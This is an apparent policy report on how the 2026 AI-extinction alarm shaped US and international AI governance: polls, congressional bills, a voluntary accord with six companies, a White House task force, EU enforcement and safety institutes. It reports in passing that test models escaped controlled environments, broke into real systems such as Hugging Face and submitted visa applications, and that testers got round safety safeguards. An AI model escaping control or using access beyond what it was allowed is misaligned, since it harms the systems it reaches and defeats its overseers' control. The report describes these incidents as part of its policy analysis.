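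Voters can have good reason to put other issues ahead of AI, as a family that can't pay its rent does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about superintelligence, said of the October Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI was an important consideration but was not most Americans' top concern, and shouldn't be. Even so, AI's low salience means that politicians feel little electoral pressure over it. In a district where 100,000 people vote, the 4% in Puck's poll would be 4,000 voters. If nine in ten of them (an invented figure) would support their usual party whatever it did about AI, only 400 votes could be won or lost over the issue, and those voters may not all want the same policy.

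### An issue without a party

For concern to affect an election, voters also need to see a difference between the candidates. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. On economic policy, that share was at most 27%, since 37% agreed with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans.

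Since neither party owns the issue of AI, it is an opportunity for whichever claims it first, and it has so far avoided the partisan division that Leicht fears. But a voter who wants stricter AI laws and trusts neither party to write them has no obvious way to vote for such laws.

Distrust of government makes it harder for concern about AI to become political demand. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February survey, Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively. The people most worried about AI therefore also have less faith in the government that would have to act. This may partly reflect who was president, and could reverse under a Democrat.

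When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% the AI companies. Independent experts can inspect a model, but they can't stop a company from releasing it unless a legislature gives them the power.

### Which messages move people

Advocates have tried to find out which arguments would turn concern into action. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most, while those about extinction mobilised them least. The team wants to build public support for action on AI risk, so it has a reason to find the public persuadable.

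The result fits the polls well. Most people say they are concerned about human survival, but they have heard of many possible apocalypses and don't know what to do about this one. By contrast, a parent can picture a chatbot on a child's phone. A test of this size can separate a strong message from a weak one but can't reliably rank messages that performed about equally well. It also relies on people saying they would act, which is much easier than acting.

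The message test also predates September 2026, which is a serious limitation, because much of that month's news was about the kind of risk that had mobilised people least. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that within ten years above 10%. AI's place among Navigator's top-five issues then rose faster than at any other time that year. Perhaps people respond differently to warnings of extinction when they come from those who build the technology rather than from a campaign message. But OpenAI had also revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and people were worried about work. The polls can't show which of these caused the rise, so the message test would be worth running again.

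Leicht's point about visible problems also applies to campaigning on whatever mobilises people best. Advocates who care mostly about catastrophe may instead create demand for job protection and chatbot rules.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics make the opposite objection, that extinction messages work too well and draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming through biased decisions, surveillance, fraud and faked images. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, was titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Some critics add that AI companies benefit, because a discussion of hypothetical superintelligence does them less harm than a lawsuit about a product they already sell.

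The argument assumes that people can only worry so much, so more concern about one danger means less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then reported how much various AI risks concerned them.

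People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This contradicts the critics' view that such headlines reduce concern about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, so that concern had plenty of room to fall.

The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. They averaged 3,600 people each, enough to detect a large drop in concern about immediate harms, though they could have missed a drop of a point or two. The autumn polls are consistent with these results. After a month of news about human extinction, Quinnipiac's respondents were still more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and 84% of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to workers.

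However, reading a few headlines is very different from living through years of coverage. The critics' best point is also mainly about institutions, which can't divide their attention as easily as people can. A newspaper has limited pages, a foundation has a limited budget, and a Senate committee that spends its morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether extinction warnings reduce institutions' attention to present harms, and the answer might vary by institution. The warnings could even increase that attention, if they get a committee interested in AI and its members then find present harms easier to legislate on.

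### Whether lawmakers respond

Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), which Signé summarises, is the most direct evidence on whether American politicians follow the public on AI. Schiff collected about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public, along with messages about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. He sorted them by whether they treated AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter, then used time-series models related to the Granger test to see whether discussion rose among the public before it rose among politicians.

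In general, public concern about AI did become political demand, but this held for the economic frame and not for the ethical one. Public worry about jobs may therefore be more likely to reach Congress than worry about fairness or control, even when both are common.

Twitter users were not a representative sample of voters, and the study ended two years before ChatGPT. Few people tweeted about AI in 2018, and many of them probably worked with it. Politicians and the public could also have been reacting to the same news, with the public posting first because they didn't need a press office's approval. Tweeting about a subject also doesn't commit a politician to doing anything about it.

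Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff addressed the problem of shared causes with an experiment, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Working with an AI policy organisation, they emailed more than 7,000 state legislators either a story about AI's effects or expert information, and compared how many engaged with each. Stories drew at least as much engagement as expert information, although one might expect legislators to want facts on such a technical subject. The experiment shows that an outside group can interest legislators without a surge of public opinion behind it, but not how they would vote on a bill that a large company opposed.

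Legislators also respond to what they believe voters want, and their staff shape those beliefs. In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Inflation was on 93% of their lists and AI or data centres on 6%, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The polling available that spring and summer supported the staff's view. A member of Congress who relied on it would have spent very little time on AI before the September alarm, and would then have had a few weeks to reconsider before election day.

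## Did the alarm of September 2026 change United States policy?

A voluntary safety accord followed the alarm of September 2026 within about three weeks, and a White House task force followed within four. The alarm did not produce a federal law. President Trump opposed new rules, members of Congress could not agree on a bill, and the House left for its election recess without voting on one.

### Where policy stood in August

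Broadband Breakfast reported in September 2026 that congressional committees had cleared 11 AI bills, but House leaders had taken none of them to the floor. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced one of the more demanding bills in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems.

On 2 June, Trump had also signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, companies could also give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. But this review is voluntary and gives the government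 no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

So federal officials had a way to examine frontier models three months before the alarm, if the companies agreed.

They soon had a stronger reason to want one. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had escaped their controlled environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

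### The warnings

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Platforms generally count views, so the number of people was probably lower, though still very large for a resignation.

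Coxon wrote that the companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that some people developing AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. In the same week Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late. Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful, but Coxon said that his fears were not a marketing stunt.

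The Associated Press described the posts as mainly a judgement about where the industry was heading. They did not disclose a new accident. The change was in who gave the warning and how many people heard it. The incidents lawmakers later cited were the ones the companies had disclosed in the summer.

### Two busy weeks in Congress

Politicians responded within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders said on 9 September that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Over the following week several efforts with members from both parties appeared or revived, which Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes:

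- Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that such systems could damage computer infrastructure.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, promoted the Frontier Act, their broader bill on the largest developers.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, pressed for a law requiring a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut a system down.
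- Representatives Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, which also planned to work on a federal framework.

Only the caucus was new. The three bills already existed, and the alarm gave their sponsors an audience. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which advocates bring out proposals they prepared earlier.

But the opportunity passed before Congress adopted any of the proposals. On 15 September, a week after Coxon's posts, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Several Republican senators said their party's policy lunch that day had not discussed AI regulation in depth. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote. The majority leader,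 John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released its text.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

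By 29 September the main Senate talks, now between Klobuchar and the Republican committee chairman Ted Cruz, had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that both senators ruled out committee action before the elections. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. The House was taking a six-week recess that would end after election day.

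Lack of time was part of the problem. Most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes, which takes time to negotiate even when both parties are willing. Still, Congress can pass a law quickly after a crisis. Solender points to several large bipartisan laws that it passed in 2021 and 2022 after shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic. One of them, the gun safety law of June 2022, came 32 days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The president also wanted to sign that law. The alarm of September 2026 involved no victims whom voters could picture, and it did not have the president's support.

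Cruz and Klobuchar's difficulty also shows how much senators can disagree about what "AI regulation" should involve. A senator could be sincerely worried about AI and still vote against every bill on offer. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws (preemption) if the federal standard was too weak. Republicans generally wanted industry to help set any standard. Senator Thom Tillis, who rejected Trump's dismissal of the danger, thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then write some of the results into law.

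### The administration's case

Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, made a case for not legislating. It had four main parts.

Trump wrote on 14 September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he told reporters that AI models were so complex that it was very hard for someone to come in and examine them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used them to do harm.

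They also said restrictions would help China. Johnson argued that companies could slow down voluntarily, but that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium. Trump said the race had no second place.

Trump called the fear of extinction a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He found it suspicious that business leaders were asking for regulation that he thought could bankrupt them. Johnson said the concerns were overstated.

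Finally, Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and that consensus had been "elusive". His point about obsolescence is a version of the old worry that legislators will write rules for the wrong technology.

The argument about existing powers is partly right. Someone who uses AI to hack a computer or rob a bank can already go to prison. The law is less clear when a model breaks into a computer and no person intended it to. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, but a court has yet to settle the question. Anthropic warned investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm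 from its chatbots. Prosecutions and lawsuits also mostly come after the damage, so when the damage could be irreversible, they are a poor substitute for testing.

The argument about China has more force against a pause than against the main bills in Congress. A one-sided pause could let a rival catch up, as the model of two racing states suggested. But a duty to test a model or publish a safety plan might delay a developer by weeks rather than years. The administration also seems to have seen some room for cooperation. In late September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China because the United States was ahead.

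As for the hoax claim, nobody can prove that AI will or won't cause human extinction. Trump could worry about models breaking into computer systems without believing in that danger, and two weeks after his post he signed an accord that dealt with such break-ins.

### The order and the accord of 29 September

On 15 September Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The meeting took place two weeks later. Trump signed two documents that day, only one of which concerned safety.

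The other was an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers whatever existing law defines as AI, and old rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

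The order governs the words agencies use and requires nothing of AI companies, but it could still cause confusion. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean AI far beyond human ability, whereas the government's term now also covers spam filters. Anyone drafting a ban would have to define the word carefully.

The safety document was the accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed it with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Its four points, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and Duball describe them, come to this:

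1. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. It gives the staff responsible enough authority to stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they shouldn't.
3. It brings in an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. It forms a committee of its board of directors to review the reports of both internal and external auditors.

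Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no enforcement mechanism, and a company could drop it without breaking the law, so it belongs on the second step of the readiness scale. Its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead, since the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

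Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised them before. That makes it hard to credit the accord with much new safety work. For example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord was signed.

The accord may still have had some effect on the companies that had done least. Those without a strong safety team now have to create one or explain publicly why they haven't. An agreement among competitors also makes each of them a little less afraid that being careful will make it fall behind, although this one does not require any of them to slow down.

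### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a vice chair. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members.

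The Force had to respond to an incident almost at once. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the Force's first "action". The Force had formally adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

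It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that failed anyway. A president can create a task force of officials without asking Congress, but its charter can't impose a legal duty on private companies, because that takes a statute or a rule made under one. The Force therefore has to rely on persuasion and the existing powers of its members' agencies.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often used that power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. If an AI company advertised that outside auditors had approved its controls when they hadn't, the FTC might have a case. It would be much harder to sue a company for missing a target it had only promised to aim for. Ferguson's commission would also have to be willing to sue a company whose chief executive had signed the accord beside the president.

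*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry form a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model from finance, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a body of this kind for American stockbrokers, can fine or expel its members. Those penalties are effective because federal law requires almost every firm that trades for the public to belong to such a body, and because the commission supervises it. An AI body without a similar law could set useful standards, but a developer that disliked them could leave.

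### The 31 December deadline

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the Force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
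| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal rules for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent committee of its board to meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies also promised roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. The deadlines are voluntary, like the accord, and the consequences of missing one are unclear.

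The dates make the promises easier to check. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, but the name would tell them little. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor how models behave.

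Suppose one company hires a firm to read its safety policies and write a private letter to the board, while another lets its auditor test unreleased models, inspect records of the models' behavior, and publish the findings. Both companies have met the deadline, but only the second has given outsiders a good chance of discovering a dangerous model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's approach to auditing a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may conduct them, but the question is fair. Unlike financial auditors, who work to published standards and can lose their licences, auditors of frontier models have no comparable settled standards. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating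 them.

One test suggested by Edelman's account of symbolic politics is whether a measure has ever changed a decision. The accord will pass that test if an auditor's finding delays a release or makes a company fix a fault it would otherwise have left alone.

### The midterm elections

Americans voted on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's posts. Money from the AI industry had entered the campaign long before the posts. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

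Brockman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then signed the same accord. Since both could accept its terms while paying for opposite sides of a campaign over AI law, the accord probably demanded little.

Some of the money went to advertisements about other subjects. When Leading the Future's network attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York, it ran advertisements about his past job at the software company Palantir and that company's work for the immigration authorities. Viewers could have watched them without learning that AI policy was the reason for the spending. This tactic makes sense for a group that wants to win, because if only a few percent of voters rank AI first, an advertisement about something else will usually do more damage.

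For this reason, a win or loss by a candidate backed by AI money can't show that voters were choosing between views of AI risk. The groups' overall records are no better as evidence, because a group can choose races it expects to win. A group might support 40 candidates, 30 in seats their party always holds and 10 in close contests. If all 30 win, along with 5 of the other 10, the group can claim 35 wins out of 40, even if its money didn't change a single vote.

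National results have the same problem. Midterm elections usually go against the president's party, and most voters in 2026 had other priorities and saw little difference between the parties on AI. A good year for either party would be consistent with AI risk having mattered a lot or not at all.

By September, opposition to data centres had spread through communities of both parties, giving some candidates a visible, local AI issue to campaign on. But a vote against a data centre doesn't show support for testing frontier models, so officials would be wrong to treat it as a mandate for safety law.

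The White House seems to have felt this pressure. Trump said that at the meeting where the companies signed the accord, they also agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular". The companies offered neighbours something more concrete than the promise of self-policing they gave people worried about losing control of AI.

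Better evidence about votes would come from asking the same people about AI and their voting intentions before and after the alarm, or from showing advertisements about AI risk in some randomly chosen areas but not others. A local referendum on a data centre would also give clear evidence, but only of voters' views on that data centre.

### The bills that remained

Interest in legislation outlasted the elections. In December the news site Transformer covered the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills under the headline *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees will have to start over.

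The bills that members were promoting in September show what they will have to settle.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Large developers publish their safety frameworks, with information on catastrophic risk | Mainly the developer |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | The department, if a developer refuses to take part |
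| Lieu and Moran | Powerful frontier models have a kill switch | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Kennedy | AI systems have a kill switch | The company |

The Frontier Act has lighter testing requirements than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It relies on developers to assess and publicly describe their own models. Trahan told a meeting in Washington that her bill "should just be the start", and that it would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where people could see it, instead of inside the national security agencies. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the government do the testing. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to formalize it.

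That bill, as introduced in 2025, also bars developers from releasing an advanced system unless they take part in the programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. This gives the government leverage over a company that won't cooperate, but less over one that cooperates, fails the test and wants to release the model anyway.

The kill-switch bills apply later, once a model is running. Kennedy's bill leaves the switch with the company, which would know its system best but might hesitate to shut down a product that earns it billions of dollars. Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown. Either switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the model is still on computers the company controls. Neither would help with a model that thieves had copied or that its developer had published for anyone to download.

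Preemption may determine whether any of this passes. The Frontier Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. Companies would have one set of rules across the country, and people in states without an AI law would gain some protection. But states would lose the power to go further, and three years is a long time when models improve so fast. Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike this provision, even though the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

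Finally, a bill's start date matters. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its testing programme. Even if the new Congress passed the bill unusually fast, say on 1 March 2027, testing could hardly begin before June, assuming the department could find enough qualified people. Companies would have released several more generations of models by then.

### What the alarm probably caused

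The dates roughly separate what the alarm added from what was already happening. The steps in this table come from the six-step scale.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Step | Likely part played by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary review of models | Voluntary commitment, for companies | None, since it came first |
| Mid-September | Letter from Hawley and Blumenthal, new House caucus | Talk | Large |
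| September | Push for the testing, transparency and kill-switch bills | Proposed law | Moderate, since the bills already existed |
| 29 September | Order renaming AI | None, since it doesn't concern safety | Unclear |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Voluntary commitment | Probably large |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary commitment, with officials to oversee it | Probably large |
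| 3 December | Deadlines for auditors and controls | Voluntary commitment | Indirect, through the accord |

There is a fairly good case that the alarm led to the accord. Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September and signed a document about controlling it on 29 September. Johnson announced the White House meeting a week after Coxon's posts, while answering questions about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Rugaber and colleagues say the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. It is hard to think of another reason for holding it that month.

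The summer's incidents are the main alternative explanation for the accord. They gave Coxon's warning much of its credibility, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited them. The White House might have reacted to them without the alarm. But no accord came in the weeks after the companies' disclosures, and then one appeared three weeks after the posts. Most likely the alarm added urgency to a problem the incidents had already exposed. An election five weeks away and the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown added to the pressure.

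This outcome partly fits Kingdon's theory. The accord that succeeded consisted mostly of things companies already did or had promised, so it needed little drafting, and it didn't need any votes. In the equation that Jones and colleagues use, the effort of reaching a decision was far lower for an accord than for a law, so the same rise in attention was enough to produce an accord but not a law.

The rest of the outcome is awkward for them, because Hawley and Blumenthal had a complete text, a year of preparation, sponsors from both parties and a recent example of the danger, and still didn't get a vote. The bill was ready in most of the ways that advocates can control, but the president and the congressional leaders hadn't agreed to it, and more drafting wouldn't have changed that.

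Downs thought that bodies created at a peak of public attention usually outlast that attention, and the Force was still setting deadlines three months after Coxon resigned. But the Force will be easier to abolish than the agencies Downs had in mind, because Congress didn't create it. Trump ended Biden's AI order with a signature, and he or his successor could end the Force the same way.

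## Do the laws and institutions created since 2023 amount to readiness?

The laws and institutions created since 2023 make society only partly ready. The peak of attention that year led to some binding rules and trained staff. As of December 2026, the European Union can inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their makers, California can penalise large developers that don't publish their safety practices, and a British institute employs people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But the institute has no legal right to access a model, European officials have barely begun to use their powers, and nobody has shown that any of these bodies could stop a dangerous model in time.

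| Measure | Does it bind? | Who enforces it | Used by early December 2026? | Weakened? | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | No | Nobody | Yes, they helped to start safety institutes and an expert report | Yes, later summits stressed growth | Voluntary commitment |
| British and US institutes | No, companies choose to give access | Nobody | Yes, both have tested models | Partly, both have narrower remits | Capacity shown to work, for some faults |
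| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, for information requests | No, but the EU delayed other parts of the law | Staffed capacity |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | Yes, companies publish safety plans | Not so far | Binding law |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | No | Yes, as a condition of signing | Binding law, not yet in force |
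| Manchester Compact | No | Nobody | No, Britain has only proposed it | No | Talk |
| Outside assessors at AI companies | Only by agreement with the company | Nobody | Yes | Not so far, though companies can remove findings from reports | Capacity shown to work, for some faults |

### The summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Quartz, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak listed three achievements: a declaration on the biggest threats, a deal to vet companies' models before release, and a global expert panel inspired by the United Nations' climate panel. The panel led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the vetting deal led to the voluntary tests that the new institutes carry out.

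At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish, by the following summit, the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. Some companies missed the publication deadline and faced no penalty.

The emphasis then shifted away from safety. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told attendees that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. India's meeting in February 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit.

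In November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact at the G20, a group of large economies, requiring AI systems that affect human life or security to be auditable. Deccan Herald noted that the proposal conflicted with the Trump administration's rejection of centralised international control of AI.

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, and on 2 September the group's members agreed on *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that all the members also supported relying on existing regulators over creating new ones for AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six days after the agreement. Within three weeks of it, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was promising to use the next G20 presidency to broker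 a global deal on AI.

The summits by themselves are weak evidence of readiness, because their agreements do not bind any country. But they helped create bodies that have outlasted the change of emphasis, much as Downs expected of institutions founded at a peak of attention.

### The institutes

Britain's institute is the stronger of the two announced around the Bletchley summit. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added £500 million, but that sum covers much more than the institute. It is for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

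The US institute started with far less funding, a $10 million appropriation in 2024. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and stopped working on bias, while the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Neither institute has a legal right to examine a model. They depend on agreements like those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August 2024. A company can refuse access, offer it too late to be useful, or release a model regardless of what the testers find.

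Even so, the tests have found faults. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US center had discovered two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. This meets the standard for the top step of the scale, because government staff found faults and a company corrected them.

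The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons and other dangerous projects. The testers got round the safeguards in every system they tried. But between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the biological safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The safeguards were clearly improving, but needing seven hours would not stop a determined attacker.

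In both examples the company wanted to fix the problem. It would be much harder to deal with a fault that nobody could fix quickly in a model worth billions of dollars, and the institutes have no power to delay a release.

They may not know how to make such a model safe either. On 29 November 2026 the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will reliably do what its developers want. They added that no reliable evidence suggested current techniques could keep more capable systems safe (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). So the best-staffed public testing body says it can find some dangers but doesn't know how to rule them out.

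### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the most demanding law so far for companies that build frontier models. All makers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

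These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct problems and have models withdrawn, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

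The Office used its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. A request for information is the mildest of the Office's powers, and evaluating a model against its developer's wishes would be a much better test of the Office.

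It would also need enough people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, hardly more than one per company that received a request. The unit could concentrate on the five or six companies with the most capable models, but each of those has far more people building models than the unit has checking them.

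In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about it from a company blog post. The EU's AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, and the law's reporting duty may not clearly cover a model that is still in testing. But the officials who oversee such models learned of a serious incident at the same time as the public. The Office has since opened channels for complaints and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might give it earlier warning of future incidents.

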